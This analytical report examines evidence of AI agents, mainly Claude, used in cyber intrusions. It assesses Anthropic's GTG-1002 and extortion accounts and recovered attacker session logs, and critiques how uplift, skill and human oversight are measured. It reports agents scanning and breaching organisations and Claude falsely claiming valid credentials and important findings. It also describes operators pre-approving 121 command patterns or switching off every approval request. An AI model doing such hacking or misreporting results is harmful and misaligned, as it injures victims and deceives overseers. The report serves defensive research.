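The full report gives example timings for two parts of the operation. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and people spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and people spent 5 to 20 minutes on review and approval.

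The smallest human share of the combined time comes from pairing the shortest review with the longest run, and the largest from doing the opposite:

2 / (240 + 2) = 0.8%

10 / (60 + 10) = 14%

The second example gives a range of 1.4% to 14%. If longer reviews went with longer runs, which seems more likely, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the time in both examples.

Anthropic separately estimates that human involvement was 10 to 20% of "total effort". This is compatible with the timings because effort and time are different quantities. The timed examples cover two parts of the operation, while total effort may include choosing targets, building the scaffold and fixing problems. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, because the agent might spend it waiting for a slow scan or reading more files than a person could read in a week.

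The timings are more useful for estimating how many agents one person could direct. Dividing agent time by human time, as Olsen and Wood did for robots, gives about 18 to 30 agents per operator if longer runs had longer reviews. Queues and the effort of switching between targets would reduce this number.

It would fall further if Anthropic undercounted the human minutes. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured them. Its records could show when an operator answered Claude, but not whether she had spent the time before that reading, taking a break or testing a password in another program. They might also leave out any work she did after replying.

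### False results and failed intrusions

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It presented credentials that didn't work as valid, and publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham told Congress that the campaign used no fundamentally new attack techniques.

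It is unclear how this checking fits with the short time humans spent. Testing 50 claimed passwords by hand at a minute each would take an operator 50 minutes, more than twice as long as the longest review in the database example. The agents may have done much of the testing themselves, or the operators may have done it outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it. It is also unclear how often Claude's claims were wrong, since "frequently" could mean a tenth of them or half.

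SC Media calculated that the group succeeded against 10 to 17% of its targets, if "a handful" means three to five. The failures might reflect good defences or weaknesses in the AI. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thinks Claude's false reports of success may help explain them. He also points out, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), that Anthropic gives little detail about what happened. Nobody can tell whether 10 to 17% is low for such targets without knowing the success rate of a similar group working without AI.

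Even a rough success rate can't be calculated from the extortion report. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems, and Anthropic reports that at least 17 organisations were potentially affected, but it doesn't say how many the operator seriously tried to enter.

### The ten-person team

Anthropic claimed that GTG-1002 used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, which Graham called a preliminary estimate. Klein similarly told CyberScoop that the work would have taken about ten people. This is Anthropic's most relevant claim for measuring uplift because, unlike the 80 to 90% figure, it compares the operation with the number of people it would have needed without the agent.

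However, Anthropic hasn't published how it arrived at ten. The number may not be independent of the other estimate, since replacing nine members of a ten-person team would be a 90% reduction in labour. The estimate also relies on the assumption that a human team would have done the same work. A team of ten might have skipped most of the scanning, chosen five promising targets and broken into just as many organisations.

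Saving labour is also different from increasing what the group could achieve. A state intelligence service can presumably assign ten hackers to an important operation. If it would have done so without the agent, the agent might not have changed the number of successful intrusions, even though it freed nine people for other work. For a lone criminal who can't hire nine colleagues, the same saving might make it possible to attack ten companies instead of one.

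Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks like GTG-1002's. The campaign is weak evidence for this because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group had built its own scaffold. The extortion operator's skill is harder to judge. The operator's file of detailed hacking methods suggests considerable knowledge, but the operator might have copied it or asked an AI to write it.

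### Criticism and replies

Many security researchers objected to the GTG-1002 report, though not all of their objections were about how much the AI did. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners.

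This reply partly answers the complaint about helping defenders, but organisations outside those arrangements still couldn't check their systems. Publishing the indicators would have helped confirm that the intrusions happened, but would have revealed little about how much of the work Claude did, because an address looks the same whether a person or an agent uses it.

Jen Easterly, who formerly led the US government's cybersecurity agency, raised objections more directly related to uplift. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that the public still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the outputs were. Anthropic's timings and approval points partly show how often people intervened. Its report doesn't show which tasks Claude accelerated compared with standard tools, which matters because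 Claude relied heavily on open-source hacking software. Scanners could already examine thousands of machines without an AI agent, so some of the automation may have been available before.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected this and other criticisms, including an offensive-security specialist's complaint that outsiders could verify little of the report. Anthropic has commercial and political interests in how people see AI risk, and Meta was a competitor that released open models, but neither company's motives show how much of the work Claude did.

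The Stack contrasts Anthropic's account with one that the security company Volexity published a month earlier about a different group. That group's nonsensical decisions, its tempo and the variety of its campaigns led Volexity to infer the use of language models. Volexity also published technical indicators and warned that no single piece of evidence could prove AI use. Its evidence was more open to inspection than Anthropic's but supported a more modest claim, because nonsensical decisions may reveal that someone used a model without showing how much of the work the model did.

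Other analysts accepted Anthropic's account. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy memo, repeats the 80 to 90% figure and concludes that people had moved from operating to supervising. It adds that Claude Code needed custom scaffolding to do this and that the operation's impact is unknown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* treats the case as the start of a new era but says the attack was not entirely autonomous.

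Klein, of Anthropic, called the campaign the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic" because it still needed a human operator. The critics are right that Anthropic hasn't substantiated the percentage. But the timings, request rate and approval points, if accurate, indicate that agents did most of the hands-on work while people made a small number of important decisions.

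Some later accounts dropped these qualifications. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic reported a "fully automated" and self-directed attack, though they also mention limited human intervention. *FragBench* (2026) includes the 80 to 90% figure in a table of incidents and marks the evidence as directly observed. That label may refer to Anthropic's access to its own records, which readers can't see. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists more than twenty techniques from the operation and appears to rely on Anthropic's report for all of them. These works show how widely people have accepted the account, but they don't independently confirm it.

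### Which intrusions become public

Anthropic can study only the intrusions that involve Claude. It wouldn't see an attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private computer, or the part of an operation that used another company's model. Both 2025 reports suggest that the cases probably reflect how attackers use other leading models too. This is plausible, but no one can test it with records from one provider alone.

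Detection may also favour unusually automated campaigns. Anthropic says GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered the company's detection systems. If 10 groups used agents heavily and 90 used them only occasionally, a provider that detected half of the heavy users and 5% of the others would find about five heavy users and four or five occasional ones. Heavy users would then make up about half of the detected groups, but only 10% of all groups.

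The bias could also run in the opposite direction, since the most capable groups may be better at hiding. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a prominent American model when they could build something private. Saade suggested that the group might have wanted people to notice. If so, the GTG-1002 case may not show how spies use agents when trying to stay hidden. But the group may have just wanted the best available model, as Graham implied to Congress.

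Companies then choose which of the detected cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's published cases as the most notable and novel ones, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The report covers cases disclosed in 2026 and includes indicators of compromise, but it gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, as Martin points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). Without a count of all the detected cases, readers can't tell what share of the detected operators work like GTG-1002.

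### Facts needed for an uplift estimate

In its 2026 report, Anthropic tries to measure how much AI increases the speed, scale and depth of attacks. Neither of the 2025 accounts includes a comparison group working without AI, which is needed to measure that increase.

The GTG-1002 account supplies some of the facts an estimate would need.

| Fact needed | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| Number of targets and how far each attack got | About 30 targets and a handful of breaches |
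| Results of the same or a similar group without AI | An estimate that the work would have taken ten people, but no results |
| Number of operators and their skill | A description of the group as well resourced and professional |
| Hours people worked, including preparation | Ranges for two parts of the operation |
| Agent actions and human interventions, with definitions | Thousands of requests at the peak and perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign |
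| How often people rejected or changed the agent's plan | No figures |
| Share of the agent's claims that were false | "Frequently" and "occasionally" |
| Work done with other models or by hand | None, since Anthropic sees only Claude's use |
| Number of similar cases detected but not published | No figures |

Some of these facts could identify victims or help attackers, but a company could publish most of them as counts. It could also let an outside investigator check the counts against the usage records without publishing the records.

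The group's earlier results would be especially valuable. Suppose that in a typical month before it used agents, ten people attacked ten organisations and broke into two. With agents, one person attacks 30 and breaks into four. The success rate has fallen from 20% to 13%, but the number of breaches has doubled, and breaches per operator have risen from 0.2 to 4. Agents might not have caused all of this change, because the group could have gained experience or switched to easier targets. Comparing the group over the same period with similar groups that hadn't adopted agents would help separate these explanations.

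## What attackers' recovered session logs show

Anthropic's accounts of the 2025 intrusions summarise what operators told Claude. Outsiders can now read some operators' instructions directly, because coding agents keep records on the machines where they run and some attackers leave those machines exposed. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) examines what four agents leave behind, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Findings from studies of these records seem to conflict on whether attackers still need skill.

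### An unskilled operator and 14 companies

In June 2026, the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. An attacker had broken into a server and used it to attack other organisations. The server's owner downloaded the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine. The files included more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions, which recorded the attacker's prompts, the agents' tool use and the models' reasoning. They also contained evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies.

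According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker did almost all the hacking through Claude, often with instructions as vague as "recon this". Claude identified exposed services, looked for weaknesses and collected data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical ability the attacker seemed to lack. The attacker also carelessly asked Claude to edit a résumé that included the attacker's full name.

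After each successful breach, Claude wrote a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth. The logs show that the attacker broke in and took data, but nothing in them confirms that the attacker made any money, although a sale could have happened elsewhere.

### Talos on skill

In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published a study of many attackers' logs and concluded that an attacker's skill "largely determines" how well they can use AI and how much impact they have. According to Axios' summary, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), experienced hackers could automate the search for unknown flaws, while novices struggled to get beyond building tools.

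One novice hunting for bugs to report for money kept telling the model to "be creative" without suggesting where to look. At the other extreme, the builders of a framework called Hephaestus prepared more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 playbooks. The framework could then carry out an intrusion without human intervention, and its operators compromised several targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. Much of the human skill went into preparation, so a log of the attack itself would show little of it.

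Other attackers were skilled in one area but not in another. Talos rated the operator of a bulk-email business as intermediate to advanced at running email systems but novice to intermediate at software development. The AI built most of the email platform, but throughout the recorded sessions the platform had a fault that made Gmail restrict its messages. The operator often noticed implausible results but relied on the AI to find the cause.

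### Whether the findings conflict

| | OALABS | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One | Many |
| Outcome | Companies breached | Quality of the tools and what attackers achieved with them |
| Evidence of skill | Vague prompts and careless mistakes | Prompts, questions, code and working notes |

The two findings can both be true. Suppose an unskilled attacker breaches no companies a month without AI and 14 with an agent, while a skilled attacker goes from 10 to 40. Skill still has a large effect, as Talos concluded, but the agent has made the unskilled attacker dangerous. To tell whether agents have made skill less important, researchers would also need to know how much skill mattered without AI, which neither study measured.

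The difficulty of the targets matters too. An attacker who will accept any victim can fail almost everywhere and still breach many organisations. One operator in Talos's study had a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collected data from 54 targets, a number equal to about 0.6% of the list. Talos rated this person as a novice-to-intermediate developer, so the case seems to resemble OALABS's more closely than Talos's general conclusion would suggest. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software is much harder, and skill may matter more for that work.

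The main weakness of both studies is that the researchers inferred skill partly from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose 100 attackers use agents, half succeed, and skill makes no difference. Raters who know the results might call 40 of the 50 successful attackers skilled, but only 10 of the 50 unsuccessful ones. The "skilled" group would then have an 80% success rate and the "unskilled" group 20%, purely because of how the raters labelled them.

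Short, vague prompts are weak evidence by themselves that OALABS's attacker was unskilled, although OALABS may well be right. An expert who trusts the agent might also type "recon this". In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the experienced testers who directed agents all began by delegating the whole task.

Files from a ransomware operation called Aurora are more useful for judging skill because researchers can look for work the operator did without the agent. CloudSEK, a security company, found the operator's shell history (a record of commands entered in a terminal) alongside chat logs from Cursor. It points to a repeatable method for taking over company networks and to payments linked to more than one victim.

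Gambit Security conducted a separate investigation of Aurora. OODA Loop's description of it compares the operator to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call. The two investigations may have covered different people, or the investigators may have judged the same person differently.

The success rate also depends on which outcome researchers count. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* (2026) reports CloudSEK's finding that Aurora activity affected more than 20 organisations, with domain-level access (broad control over a network's accounts and computers) at 17. Only four had appeared on Aurora's extortion site. The success rate is therefore roughly 80% if success means domain-level access, but below 20% if it means a victim appearing on the site. The lower figure doesn't measure payments, since a victim that pays quickly may never appear there.

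### Approvals granted in advance

The operator with 9,180 hosts left evidence of how they supervised the agent. Talos recovered no conversations, only configuration files, software, logs and stolen data. One file listed 121 patterns for commands that the agent could run without asking, including checks on whether stolen credentials worked. A separate instruction file contained standing rules about thoroughness and record-keeping.

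A count of the operator's messages would miss the 121 permissions, and it is unclear when the operator granted them. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) describes how Claude Code saves commands that users have approved. If this operator's agent worked the same way, the operator may have approved the 121 patterns one at a time as the agent asked for permission. The operator would then have intervened up to 121 times during the work, instead of setting the rules before it began. Dated copies of the permissions file could show which happened.

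In another case, CloudSEK found an operator who had switched off every approval request and sent tasks to several agents through the messaging app Telegram. The operator with 121 patterns didn't have to approve routine commands either, but had limited which commands could run without a request. Researchers should code these two cases as different levels of supervision.

### Anthropic's judgements of uplift

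In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. One example of speed is an attacker who went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacker showed scale by attacking roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Depth is less clearly defined, but seems to cover both attackers' knowledge and how far they can get into a victim's systems.

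These judgements rest on investigators' views of what similar campaigns used to require. For example, Anthropic says that several of the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It describes no comparison group and doesn't say how long the same attacks typically take without AI. The investigators may be right, but readers can't tell whether AI saved the attackers days of work or only an hour.

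For one campaign, the report gives the number of targets as well as the number breached. A lone political hacker gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets, or a third. This is more informative than a count of breaches alone, although the hacker may have put much less effort into some targets than others.

Anthropic found that people mostly chose the targets, reviewed stolen data and decided how to profit from it, while agents did much of the work in between. The division of labour was broadly similar in the GTG-1002 campaign. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, based on files from an attacker's exposed server. An automated system carried out more than 900 successful exploits, and the operator then sorted through the resulting access and checked the stolen data. Some attackers also delegate part of that review to AI. Help Net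 Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports on three unrelated attackers whose uses of AI included finding valuable business information.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, a view closer to OALABS's than to Talos's. Its cases only partly support this. One espionage group included a student who had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job, so the group had some skill of its own.

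Anthropic also notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises, so an agent's independence is a poor measure of the harm it causes. These cases don't show that close supervision made the attacks worse, because operators may give their most valuable targets the most attention.

### Cases missing from the logs

Talos obtained its logs because attackers accidentally exposed them online, so this evidence leaves out attackers who secure their servers. If those attackers are also more skilled, the studies are missing many of the people whose results would best show how much skill matters.

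Even a large collection can be incomplete. OALABS's attacker had archived other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests there may have been more sessions on other machines. OALABS received its files only because a victim noticed the intrusion.

The logs include failures. In one of Talos's cases, an agent tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. In another, agents performed more than 4,200 actions and found several recordings from live-camera services, then failed to take over a server. But both operators persisted long enough to leave substantial records. An operator who gave up after an afternoon would leave much less for researchers to find, and the researchers might not consider it worth writing about.

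Researchers can also give AI too much credit when they interpret logs. Talos studied a cryptocurrency-mining operation that ran on as many as 582 hijacked machines. The operator used AI throughout the server environment, but the recovered conversations don't directly connect AI to the mining software. Calling this an AI-enabled attack would credit the agent with work the operator may have done by hand.

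### Applying the coding methods from trials

The coding methods used in trials would make these cases easier to compare:

1. *Separate the users.* OALABS's copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, whose earlier sessions were still in the files. The attacker compromised the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied it on 16 February, so dates alone may not show who wrote the prompts in between.
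2. *List every target.* Coders would record each organisation the operator tried to enter and the furthest stage reached, from scanning to payment. Fourteen breaches in 20 serious attempts would suggest a much more capable attacker than 14 in 2,000.
3. *Classify the interventions.* Coders would label the operator's messages, permission files and standing instructions as they would in a trial, without knowing whether the attack succeeded.
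4. *Rate skill from other evidence.* Different raters would use the operator's earlier work, commands typed by hand or employment history. The résumé in OALABS's files might be more useful for this than the attacker's prompts.

Some measures need only counts of prompts and commands. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* describes a lone attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about 32 prompts per session and five commands per prompt. In Anthropic's data on ordinary programming, each instruction led to around ten actions. The attacker may have supervised the agent more closely or had to correct it more often. Classifying the prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

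Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands in the Mexican case. Researchers would need to find out who or what ran the other 25% before treating the agent's logs as a full record of the attack.

Researchers can't tell from coded session logs whether skill caused better results, because the attackers' skill levels weren't randomly assigned. They could test part of the question in a closed lab by taking opening instructions from unskilled attackers and from experienced testers, adapting them to the same practice network, and running the same agent 100 times with each set. If the unskilled attackers' instructions led to success 40% of the time and the testers' 45%, skill at writing opening instructions would matter little on that network. Skill could still matter later, when the agent gets stuck or someone has to decide which lead to pursue. Testing that would require skilled and unskilled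 people to direct the agent throughout the attack.
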